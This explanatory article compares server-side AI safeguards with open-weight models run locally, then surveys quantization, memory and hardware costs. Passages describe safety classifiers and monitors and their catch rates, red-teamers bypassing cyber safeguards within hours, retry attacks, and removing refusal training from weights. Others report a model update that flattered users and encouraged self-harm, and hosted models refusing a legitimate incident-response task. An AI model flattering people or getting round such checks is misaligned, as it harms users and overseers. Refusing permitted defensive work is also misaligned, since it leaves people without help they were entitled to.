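# Consumer hardware and the AI safeguards that only a host can enforce

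## What changes when an AI model runs on the user's own machine?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The weights are set during training and hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory can run the model. Each of these numbers is also called a parameter, and people measure a model's size in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters. The model processes and produces text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

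Most users never have a model's weights. They use a hosted model over the internet, and it runs on a company's servers. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if the developer puts them online for anyone to download. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but their training data and training code usually stay private (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). An open-weight model that someone downloads and runs on their own machine is a local model.

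The difference matters for safety because much of what AI companies do to prevent misuse happens on their servers, outside the model itself. These measures, called hosted-only safeguards, work only while someone other than the user runs the model.

### A request to a hosted model

Suppose the person who looks after a small firm's computers finds signs of a break-in, pastes the log into a hosted chatbot and asks what the intruder's commands did. The purpose is innocent, but the text looks much like what an attacker might send. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models from July 2026, describes most of what happens next, and documents from Anthropic cover the rest.

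Because the user has to sign in, the company can act before it sees the log, and two people who send the same log can get different answers. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages cover identity checks, age checks and a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI gives verified defenders riskier kinds of cyber help that it withholds from everyone else. An account's history can also affect the answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the later model GPT-6 Astra, describes refusing a broader range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

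The host can also change what the model receives. It puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, and it can add more during a conversation. These additions often depend on a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to produce malware, the company's systems can steer the answer by inserting extra instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether.

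On GPT-5.6, a fast classifier sorts every conversation by topic alone. It would very likely flag a break-in log. Flagged text then goes to a slower model, which works out where the answer falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. The main reason for having two stages is to save computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar design in which the first stage can escalate a conversation but not refuse it, so it can use little computing and flag too much without annoying many users. Together with other optimisations, this cut the extra computing to less than a fifth of what an earlier classifier needed, at similar robustness.

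Checks continue while the model generates its answer. For the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity. When they detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output, runs a second check, and then resumes or ends the answer. With Astra, OpenAI added monitors for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these monitors cover every request in which the model uses tools. They can hold a task until the user has reviewed it, or stop it.

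A host can also keep a record of how its model is used. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept the inputs and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers with whom it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the policy. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was taking the opposite approach, with a safety system for business customers that retains no data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since set out an arrangement that keeps the logs in the customer's cloud storage. Who holds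 the record is still changing, but under Anthropic's arrangement the model supplier's automated systems still scan the logs to detect attacks.

The host can later act on what it learns. It can warn, restrict or ban the account, or change the model for everybody. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of its model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to show what a host can still do after release.

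All of these safeguards sometimes fail. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI then worked to fix the specific weaknesses the institute had reported, and the institute expects more of the same kind to be found. Much of the value of hosted safeguards seems to come from these continuing repairs, which require the model to stay on the company's servers.

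### The same request on a laptop

Now the same person runs an open-weight model on a laptop. They downloaded the file weeks ago, perhaps from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and could switch off the wifi before asking their question.

Nobody checks the identity of a user who runs an AI model on their own machine, and they can write any system prompt or none. No classifier screens the conversation unless they install one, and a developer who ships a filter with the weights can't stop the user from turning it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Any record of the conversation is stored on the user's own disk. If the model gives a bad or dangerous answer, there is no account to suspend, and the model will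 keep behaving the same way unless the user replaces it. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but the user can alter that behavior by changing the weights.

Most of this is good news for the person with the break-in log, which may contain passwords or customer data and never leaves the building. In a similar real case from July 2026, an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's response team wanted AI help to review more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, which kept the evidence in-house. Hugging Face afterwards advised leaving the safeguards on hosted systems in place and having a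 vetted self-run model ready for work that hosted ones reject.

The hosted safeguards failed here by blocking defenders. The local model helped because no host screened the request or the answer, and an attacker would get the same benefit for the same reason. It's hard to see how a model that a stranger runs in private could help defenders without also helping attackers.

### Why developers put models behind a server

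The argument for keeping models on servers is older than most of the safeguards above. Shevlane (2022) named it and gave it its usual form in *Structured Access*, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the main early example. The argument starts from the premise that a model is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. By keeping the model on a server, a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

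Shevlane argues that developers can't limit a model to good uses by releasing only some of the information needed to run it, whereas with medical records one can release some facts and withhold others. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers worried would say offensive things. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot. Information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back, which is a problem when a developer can't foresee what people will do with it.

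Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Hosting the model on a server provides the second kind with little extra effort, since the user has no copy to modify.

One objection is that this leaves a few companies deciding what everyone else may do. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point seems right. The first is a proposal whose value depends on the outside body that adopts it, and the rules in the walk-through above are largely the companies' own. Shevlane's argument is about how a developer should release its own model, and it doesn't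 address the fact that restricting access can't help much once another developer has published the weights of a similar one.

### Who has the weights, and who runs the computer

How open a model is and where it runs are separate questions, though people often equate "open" with "local" and "closed" with "hosted". The *International AI Safety Report* sorts models into seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based only on what the developer makes available. Where the model runs can matter more for monitoring. A model can be open or closed, and local or hosted, which gives four cases.

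| Case | Who has the weights | Who runs the model | Who can check, log or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | The developer, sometimes with cloud partners | The developer or a partner | The developer |
| Open-weight, third-party host | Anyone | A hosting company | The hosting company, if it wants to |
| Open-weight and local | Anyone | The user | The user |
| Locked on-device | The device maker, with a protected copy on the device | The user's device, under the maker's software | The maker, through limits built into the software |

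A developer can enforce safeguards on computers it doesn't own if it controls access to the model. Businesses can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule on every platform that offers the models covered by it, because nobody can get those models except on its terms. A company that hosts an open-weight model may log and filter as carefully as OpenAI does, or not at all, and the developer has no say beyond the terms of the licence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that once weights are public, monitoring, classifiers and bans cannot be "universally applied". That wording presumably reflects the fact that a careful host can still apply them to its own customers, but can't stop those who object from moving to a less careful host.

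A user can also rent a bare server and load the model's weights onto it. The server's owner knows who pays the bill and can end the contract, but ordinarily doesn't read the text going through. For safeguards, this is close to running the model on the user's own machine, except that an outside party can still shut the server off.

A locked on-device model is unusual because it runs on the user's own device, yet the user doesn't control it. Shevlane discusses several possible locks, including expiring licence keys, encrypted weights that need a secret key held in protected hardware, and models designed to break when someone retrains them. Shevlane also calls the local version of structured access an uphill struggle, and notes that the developer has no direct way to monitor use. Such a lock can preserve limits on what the software does, but the host loses most of its view of what people do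 with it.

### Control goes in two steps

The first step toward running a model on a user's own machine is publication of its weights. Until then, the developer can apply every hosted safeguard. Afterward, it can apply them only to people who choose to use its own service. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. It had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. A developer can delay publication, as Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, did with GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then offered hosted access, and published the weights last. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publication, but without the preparation. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

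If a published model needs a rack of specialised chips, nearly everyone who wants to use it must still go through a company that owns one, and that company can see and log their use or refuse it. Once the model can run on a machine that an ordinary person can buy, people can use it without any outside company being able to do this.

Organisations with their own servers could already run a published model privately, so being able to run it on consumer hardware matters much less to them than to individuals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, argues that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a worry about well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and skill. It also warns that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and re-release it for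 ordinary users to download and run directly. Both claims can be true, but the first applies to models too large for a personal machine and the second to models that fit on one. Once a capable person has removed the safeguards and shared the result, other users need only a machine powerful enough to run it.

That makes memory the thing to watch. For practical purposes the whole file of weights has to fit into a device's fast memory, and a machine with too little of it can't run the model at a usable speed however good its processor is. Four tiers cover most of what an individual might own:

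- **Phone or ordinary laptop**, with 8 to 16 GB of memory, part of which the operating system and other programs need. Huge numbers of people already have one.
- **Gaming graphics card**, with 24 to 32 GB on the card itself. People buy these for games, and the same chips are good at the arithmetic that language models need.
- **Desktop with 128 GB of unified memory**, meaning one pool that the processor and the graphics chip share, so that a much larger model fits than on a gaming card.
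- **Several machines linked together**, each holding part of the weights. A determined hobbyist can do this at home, though it is beginning to resemble a small server room.

The timing of the second step therefore depends on the model and the device. A large model may run on linked desktops soon after publication but never fit on a phone, while a small one can run on laptops the day its developer releases it.

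## How much memory does a strong model need after quantization?

Whether a published model fits on a particular machine is mostly arithmetic. For the weights alone:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers have traditionally released models at 16 bits per weight, which is two bytes, so each billion parameters takes 2 GB. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a billion parameters takes 0.5 GB, and a model that needed a server may fit on a gaming graphics card.

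Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is a useful example because it sits at that boundary and several people have measured compressed versions of it. It has 27.3 billion parameters. The file sizes below come from *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026), on the blog of the software company Quesma.

| Label | Size by the formula | Actual file | Bits per weight the file really uses |
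|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54.6 GB | 55 GB | 16 |
| 8-bit | 27.3 GB | 29 GB | 8.5 |
| 4-bit | 13.7 GB | 17 GB | 5.0 |
| 2-bit | 6.8 GB | 10.7 GB | 3.1 |
| 1-bit | 3.4 GB | 6.2 GB | 1.8 |

Quantization labels understate a model's size, by a larger margin at lower bit counts. A "2-bit" file stores only its most compressed parts at about 2 bits and keeps the others at higher precision. Two files with the same label can therefore differ a lot in size, and comparing their actual average bits per weight resolves some apparent disagreements about how far a model can shrink.

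Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the conversation. It stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Qwen3.8 27B, it takes about 2.3 GB per 32,000 tokens. A 24 GB card can hold the 17 GB file of 4-bit weights and the 4.6 GB cache for about 64,000 tokens. At the model's maximum length of 262,144 tokens, the cache takes about 18 GB, more than the weights.

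Rounding can also shrink working memory. *D-Quant* (2026) stores each value in an average of 2.26 bits. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, an 8B Qwen model scored 86.50 with this compression and 87.31 without it, and an 8B Llama model lost a similar amount. Most rival methods did reasonably well on short texts but deteriorated quickly as the texts got longer. If the result carries over to Qwen3.8 27B, the 18 GB of working memory it needs at maximum length would fall below 3 GB.

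Going down to one bit is much harder. Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration* that it cut an 8B Llama model's RULER accuracy from 84.2% to 47.8%. They traced the loss to rounding, which had scrambled the model's ranking of its few most likely next tokens. Their program detected risky steps and repaired the ranking before the model chose a token, which restored accuracy to 83.2%. So the memory needed for long texts probably won't keep local models off consumer machines for long, although both papers tested much smaller models than people would use for serious work.

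### How to store a weight in 4 bits

Suppose a model's weights include 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, say −8 to 7. The program picks a scale, here 0.1, that puts the largest weight near the end of that range. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result, and stores 7, −3, 1 and 0. When the model runs, the program multiplies the stored numbers by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. No weight is off by more than half the scale, or 0.05.

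Two bits can represent only four whole numbers, −2 to 1. A scale of 0.70 preserves the first weight but rounds the other three to zero. A scale of 0.35 brings the second weight close to its original value, at −0.35, but halves the first. Every bit removed roughly doubles the distance between the available values, so the rounding error is small for the first few bits removed and grows quickly after that.

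Real formats do this in blocks. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, describes a common 4-bit format in which 32 weights share a scale. The file must also store the scale, and a 16-bit scale spread over 32 weights adds half a bit to each. Smaller blocks would make the weights more accurate, because an unusually large weight would force coarse steps on fewer neighbours, but they would require more scales.

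Quantization can do better than rounding every weight to its nearest value, because the aim is to preserve the output of a whole layer, and errors in different weights can cancel. GPTQ (2022) adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error in those it has already rounded. AWQ (2023) uses sample text to find the small share of weights that matter most and protects them. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh et al., 2026) describes methods of this kind as having hit an "error wall" at around 3 to 4 bits. Later methods such as QTIP round groups of weights jointly and do better at 2 to 3 bits, but they are hard to implement and to apply to very large models.

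GSQ keeps the simple file format but chooses the rounding more carefully. It gives each weight a trainable score for every value the weight could take. It starts from GPTQ's choices, adds random noise to test alternatives, and gradually sharpens the scores until each weight settles on one value. Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the rounded and original layers on the same sample text. At 2 bits, GSQ beat the best earlier method of the simple kind by 4.76 points on an 8B Llama model and 4.14 points on a 70B one, averaged over a set of standard tests. It came within 1.7 points of QTIP on both.

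A second improvement is to give some weights more bits than others. A model's weights are stored in hundreds of separate tables, and rounding hurts some of them much more than others. ISTA-DASLab, the Austrian laboratory behind GSQ, used a search program to choose the precision of each table in its *Qwen3.8-27B-GSQ-RCO-GGUF* files, under a limit on total size. AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, a version of a related model, gives extra bits to the first four and last eight of its 48 layers because AtomicChat measured the most activity there.

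A developer can also round the weights during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Google did this for Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from 2025. When Unsloth tested the 12B model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit version scored 67.07% and the 16-bit version 67.15%.

Some developers now release their models in a 4-bit format to begin with. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, November 2025) covers an early large example, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's successor from July 2026, *Kimi K3*, uses a format called MXFP4. Each weight in MXFP4 is a floating-point number that can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. These values are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. Every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

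It is less clear how much a model needs to be trained in such a format. *Quantization Insights* favoured MXFP4 for models trained in it but found it worse than ordinary 4-bit files when applied after training. Yet *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, a conversion of an earlier Moonshot model by plain rounding, scored only 0.57 points lower on MMLU than the official 4-bit release. Either way, a model released at 4 bits has no larger original for a hobbyist to compress, so the easy fourfold saving is no longer available.

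### How much quality survives

Migdał's test is the most useful for someone deciding what to run at home, because it tested models on whole tasks. Many comparisons only count how often the compressed model picks the same next token as the original, even though a different token may be either a harmless paraphrase or an error that makes the task fail.

The test ran the full Qwen3.8 27B model and compressed versions made by Unsloth on rented graphics chips, and cost about $3,000. It used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; IFBench, which checks whether a model follows instructions; and Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the model attempts 89 computing tasks on its own from a command line. Migdał first reproduced the scores that Alibaba's Qwen team had published for the full model, which is a good sign that the set-up was sound.

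The 4-bit version showed no measurable loss on instruction following, science questions or command-line tasks. The 2-bit version matched the full model on instruction following but did slightly worse on science questions and noticeably worse on command-line tasks. It wrote about a quarter more tokens than the full model on tasks that both solved. The 1-bit version scored around chance on the science questions, and letting it reason for longer made its answers worse.

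With only 89 tasks, luck can move the command-line score by several points, so the test could have missed a small loss at 4 bits. Migdał notes that the 4-bit file fits on a 24 GB card with about 64,000 tokens of text, but the command-line test reserved space for 98,000. Those tokens take 7 GB of working memory on top of the 17 GB file, which leaves no room on the card for anything else. Someone repeating the test exactly would want a 32 GB card or compressed working memory.

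ISTA-DASLab measured the range between 2 and 4 bits more finely, on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025), GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench):

| Qwen3.8 27B, average bits per weight | File | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.8 GB | 100.0 | 89.9 | 85.7 |
| 3.5 | 11.8 GB | 100.0 | 89.4 | 85.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 100.0 | 88.9 | 84.6 |
| 2.75 | 9.3 GB | 100.0 | 86.4 | 82.3 |
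| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 96.7 | 84.9 | 76.6 |

At 3.5 bits the only difference is one science question. At 2.5 bits the model loses five points on science and nine on programming. These results agree quite well with those for another compressed version, *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2*, which its makers found "not measurably worse" than the original on three tests. They rate it at 2.47 bits, but it keeps some parts at 8 bits, so its 10.15 GB file works out at almost 3 bits per parameter.

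Other work from 2026 is less encouraging about 4-bit quantization. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of compressing the same models. AWQ at 4 bits lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by around 20%, and plain 4-bit rounding substantially damaged Qwen3-32B, while GPTQ generally did less harm. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, results ranged from almost no loss to severe loss, depending on model size, method and the kind of task.

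These papers are good evidence against any general rule that 4 bits is safe. They matter less to the question of who can run a strong model at home. Compressed files are public and easy to compare, so a user doesn't need the average method to work. One good version of each model is enough, and somebody usually makes one within days. (All of these tests measured ability. Whether a compressed model still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse is a separate matter.)

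A more serious gap in the benchmarks is factual knowledge. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał asked 55 compressed versions of the previous model, Qwen3.6 27B, 1,400 trivia questions. Versions above 20 GB, with 5 bits or more, scored as well as the original. Recall dropped at 3 bits and faster at 2, starting with the most obscure facts. Reasoning seems to take less space than facts. A 3.5-bit file that passes the tests in the table may already have lost details those tests don't cover, such as how a rarely used programming library behaves. Giving the model access to document search will make up for some of this loss.

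### Is one bit too few?

Ordinary compressed versions of a 27B model do collapse at 1 bit. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes this failure in use on a Mac. The 1-bit version correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia and could explain why. When asked for a one-line command, it produced one that worked, but then generated 400 tokens going through alternatives without settling on an answer.

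Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit versions of this model for agents, meaning models that act through other software, and one of its tests may explain why. The test checks whether a compressed model writes the same run of 32 tokens as the original. A model that agrees on 95% of single tokens would match only about 19% of these runs if its misses were independent. Unsloth's smallest 2-bit version above the drop matched about a quarter of the runs, and the next size down matched fewer than a tenth. A short factual answer can still be correct despite such differences, but a command to another program often has to be exactly right.

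But there are several apparent exceptions. In November 2026 Unsloth published Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 68.3% for a "1-bit" version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model, and 69.5% for a "1-bit" version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The label is misleading for the Qwen model. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the smallest version takes 72.5 GB, compared with 355 GB at 16 bits, or about 3.3 bits per weight on average. A large part of the model is a lookup table that Unsloth never stores at less than 4 bits. So the Qwen result mostly confirms that 3 bits can be enough.

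Compression can break even a large model. The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* tested about a dozen compressed versions of two large models, the 397B Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and its headline describes MiniMax as "bricked".

The strongest result at 27B comes from Prism ML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, which limits most weights to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. A weight with three possible values carries about 1.58 bits of information, and the scales raise the average to 1.71 bits per weight. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* lists average scores across 15 benchmarks: 85.07 for the original Qwen3.6 27B at 54 GB, 80.49 for the three-valued version at 5.9 GB, and 76.11 for a two-valued version at 3.9 GB. An ordinary 2-bit file scored 72.73 and was larger than either Bonsai version.

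Prism ML says the three-valued model keeps 95% of the original's intelligence. It makes about 31% more mistakes than the original, and the two-valued version makes 60% more. That difference would matter for an agent that has to get dozens of steps right. Still, 3.9 GB fits on a phone, and a model of this size is now clearly usable for some things at below 2 bits per weight, which would have been hard to predict from Migdał's 1-bit result.

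### Bandwidth sets the speed

To write one token, the chip has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. This gives a ceiling:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. At that bandwidth, a model stored in the 17 GB file can generate at most about 106 tokens per second. The chip also has to read the working memory, which lowers the limit to around 83 tokens per second with 64,000 tokens of text. Quantization therefore increases speed as well as saving storage, because a file half the size takes half as long to read.

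Actual speeds can be far lower. Apple rates the M3 Ultra chip's memory bandwidth at 819 GB per second, which would allow 48 tokens per second. TerminalBytes measured 14 on that chip, compared with 28.6 for Qwen3.6 27B, whose file is the same size. The most likely cause is that software for the newer design was still immature. The 1-bit file ran at 27 tokens per second.

How long a user waits depends on how much the model writes. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked the 4-bit version to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At its default setting, the model wrote about 25,500 tokens, most of them reasoning, and took 21 minutes. With reasoning switched off, it wrote 3,715 tokens in 137 seconds and drew a worse bicycle. A 21-minute wait is long for someone at a screen, though it may not matter for work left running overnight.

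A model can generate more than one token each time it reads its weights. A small add-on guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Unsloth found that this raised the speed of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 100 to 170 tokens per second, with no loss of accuracy, on a workstation card with much more memory than a gaming card. The gain is smaller on machines with less bandwidth.

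A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, choosing 16 out of 896 experts, plus two that are always active. At 4 bits, it reads about 52 GB per token, while a model of the same size without experts would have to read all 1.4 TB, about 27 times as much. Kimi K3 still needs the full 1.4 TB of storage, and because the choice of experts changes from token to token and can't be predicted, all of them have to be quickly accessible.

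For this reason, mixture-of-experts models suit desktops with a lot of fairly slow memory better than gaming cards, which have little memory but high bandwidth. They also make memory capacity the main limit on running strong models locally.

### From a gaming card to a server

A 320B model needs 160 GB at 4 bits, too much for a desktop with 128 GB of unified memory. At 3 bits it needs 120 GB, which fits but leaves almost nothing for the model's context and the operating system. At 2.5 bits it needs 100 GB. In practice, Unsloth lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284B model, at 162 GB for a lossless version and 103 GB for a 3-bit version, which runs on a machine with 110 GB of memory.

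At the top of the range, the formula gives 1.4 TB for Kimi K3, but the actual download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The scales account for part of the difference, and the rest is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Thirteen 128 GB desktops could hold it, with little memory left for any text. For *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, QuantTrio compressed the experts to 2.5 bits and still needed a server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chips.

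Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* lists Alibaba's largest open model as 4.9 TB at 16 bits and 397 GB in its most heavily quantized version, which needs a machine with at least 450 GB of memory.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Near 4 bits | Smaller versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B (all) | 17 GB | 11.8 GB at 3.5 bits, 8.4 GB at 2.5 bits |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 177B (about 6B) | 111 GB | 79 GB labelled 2-bit, 72.5 GB labelled 1-bit |
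| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B (13B) | 162 GB | 103 GB labelled 3-bit |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4T (95B) | 1.2 TB by the formula | 657 GB labelled 2-bit, 397 GB labelled 1-bit |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T (104B) | 1.56 TB | about 590 GB labelled 1-bit |

A model that doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory can spill into the computer's main memory or onto its disk, but it then runs more slowly. The main memory of a typical gaming desktop supplies perhaps 80 GB per second. By the speed formula, the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B could generate at most about 5 tokens per second from there. A mixture-of-experts model that reads 3 GB per token could generate about 27, which many people would find comfortable.

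Disks are another order of magnitude slower. A fast drive that reads 7 GB per second would limit the same mixture-of-experts model to about 2 tokens per second if every expert had to be read from disk. One user in a July 2025 Hacker News discussion, *Paired with programming tools like Claude Code*, put the speed of running very large models this way at about 1 token per second. Generating Willison's pelican at that rate would have taken seven hours.

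AtomicChat found a case where keeping part of a model on disk barely slows it down. Its 85 GB version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next runs at 36 tokens per second on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, while 39 GB of the file stays on disk. About 51 billion of the model's 177 billion parameters form a lookup table. The last three tokens determine which 16 short rows the model needs, so it reads less than 3 kilobytes of the table per token, from a location it can compute directly. AtomicChat explains that this method would not work for the experts, which involve gigabytes per token.

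Qwen's developers describe this model as a preview of the design of their next generation. If more developers move knowledge into such tables, the formula will overestimate the memory a local model needs, because some of the parameters can be stored on a cheap disk. For now, this applies to one model family, and the formula still holds for the rest of its weights.

### The room left below 4 bits

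Going from 16 bits to 4 made models about four times smaller with little loss of quality, but that saving can't be repeated. For Qwen3.8 27B, the 11.8 GB file is 1.4 times smaller than the usual 17 GB one and does almost as well on the tests so far, though it has probably lost some obscure facts. The 8.4 GB file is about half the size of the 17 GB one and scores several points lower on science and programming. Prism ML's results suggest that a file a third or a quarter the size of the 17 GB one is possible for a user who accepts many more mistakes.

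Models that developers release at 4 bits can't be shrunk as much, because their files start nearer 4.25 bits than 5. Going to 3.5 bits makes them only about 1.2 times smaller. Compression also sacrifices more quality for the space it saves when the bit count is already very low. When Unsloth cut the most compressed parts of one very large model from 1.56 to 1.19 bits, the file shrank by about a fifth, and the model's agreement with the original on the next token fell from 79% to 66%.

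A model can be stored in less than one bit per weight. Dadgarnia and colleagues mention an earlier method, QMoE, that did this for a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model by exploiting regularities across weights. But Kimi K3 would have to average 0.37 bits per weight to fit into 128 GB, even with no memory left for the text it processes, and none of the results above come near that while keeping the model working well.

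Better quantization alone can therefore move a model down about one class of device. A 27B model can go from a gaming card to a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and a 320B model can go from two linked desktops to one. But it can't fit today's largest open-weight models on a single personal machine. That would require training a much smaller model to do the same work, or building machines with several times more memory.

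## What does the hardware cost, and where are prices going?

Running a larger model at home takes more memory, and memory has become much more expensive since early 2025, although people usually expect it to get cheaper with time.

The clearest case is a small desktop from Framework, an American company that makes repairable computers. *Introducing the Framework Desktop* (Patel, 2025) presented it in February 2025 as a machine for gaming, heavy creative work and local AI, with up to 128 GB of unified memory. The 128 GB version cost $1,999 at launch, according to TechRadar's *Framework's Desktop is selling like hot cakes*. In January 2026, Engadget's *Framework increases Desktop prices by up to $460 due to RAM crisis* reported a price of $2,459. By July, the price had reached $3,449, according to Notebookcheck, which was 73% more than at launch for the same processor and amount of memory.

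NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop built for AI work, has also become more expensive. NVIDIA first promised a starting price of $3,000, but the machine went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. In its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), NVIDIA raised the price to $4,699, blamed the supply of memory, and said the hardware had not changed. AMD's own 128 GB machine launched in July 2026 at $3,999, according to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen AI Halo AI mini PC launches in the US* (2026).

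Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) checked the prices of six 128 GB machines in their makers' American online stores on 28 November. The cheapest used an AMD chip, and the cheapest NVIDIA machine in stock cost $2,500 more.

| Date | Machine with 128 GB | Price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Framework Desktop | $1,999 | $15.60 |
| October 2025 | NVIDIA DGX Spark | $3,999 | $31.20 |
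| January 2026 | Framework Desktop | $2,459 | $19.20 |
| February 2026 | NVIDIA DGX Spark | $4,699 | $36.70 |
| July 2026 | Framework Desktop | $3,449 | $26.90 |
| July 2026 | AMD Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 | $31.20 |
| November 2026 | GMKtec EVO-X2 (AMD chip) | $3,499.99 | $27.30 |
| November 2026 | Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box (NVIDIA chip) | $5,999.99 | $46.90 |
| November 2026 | Dell Pro Precision (same NVIDIA chip as the DGX Spark) | $7,901 | $61.70 |

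The last column divides the price of the whole computer by its memory, so that figure also covers the processor, the case and a disk whose size varies. Framework's price list gives a better idea of what the memory itself costs, because the 64 GB and 128 GB versions have the same processor. The extra 64 GB cost $400 at launch and $820 in January 2026.

The smaller versions rose only slightly in price at first, with the 32 GB and 64 GB models each costing $40 more in January than at launch. The 128 GB version, which suits large local models, rose the most. *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (Patel, 2026), a running log of Framework's price changes, explains that this version needs eight of the densest memory chips, which had gone up the most.

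### Data centres and home computers need the same chips

Nearly all working memory in phones, laptops and servers is a kind of chip called DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. AI data centres use a lot of ordinary DRAM and also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the AI processor and supplies it with data quickly.

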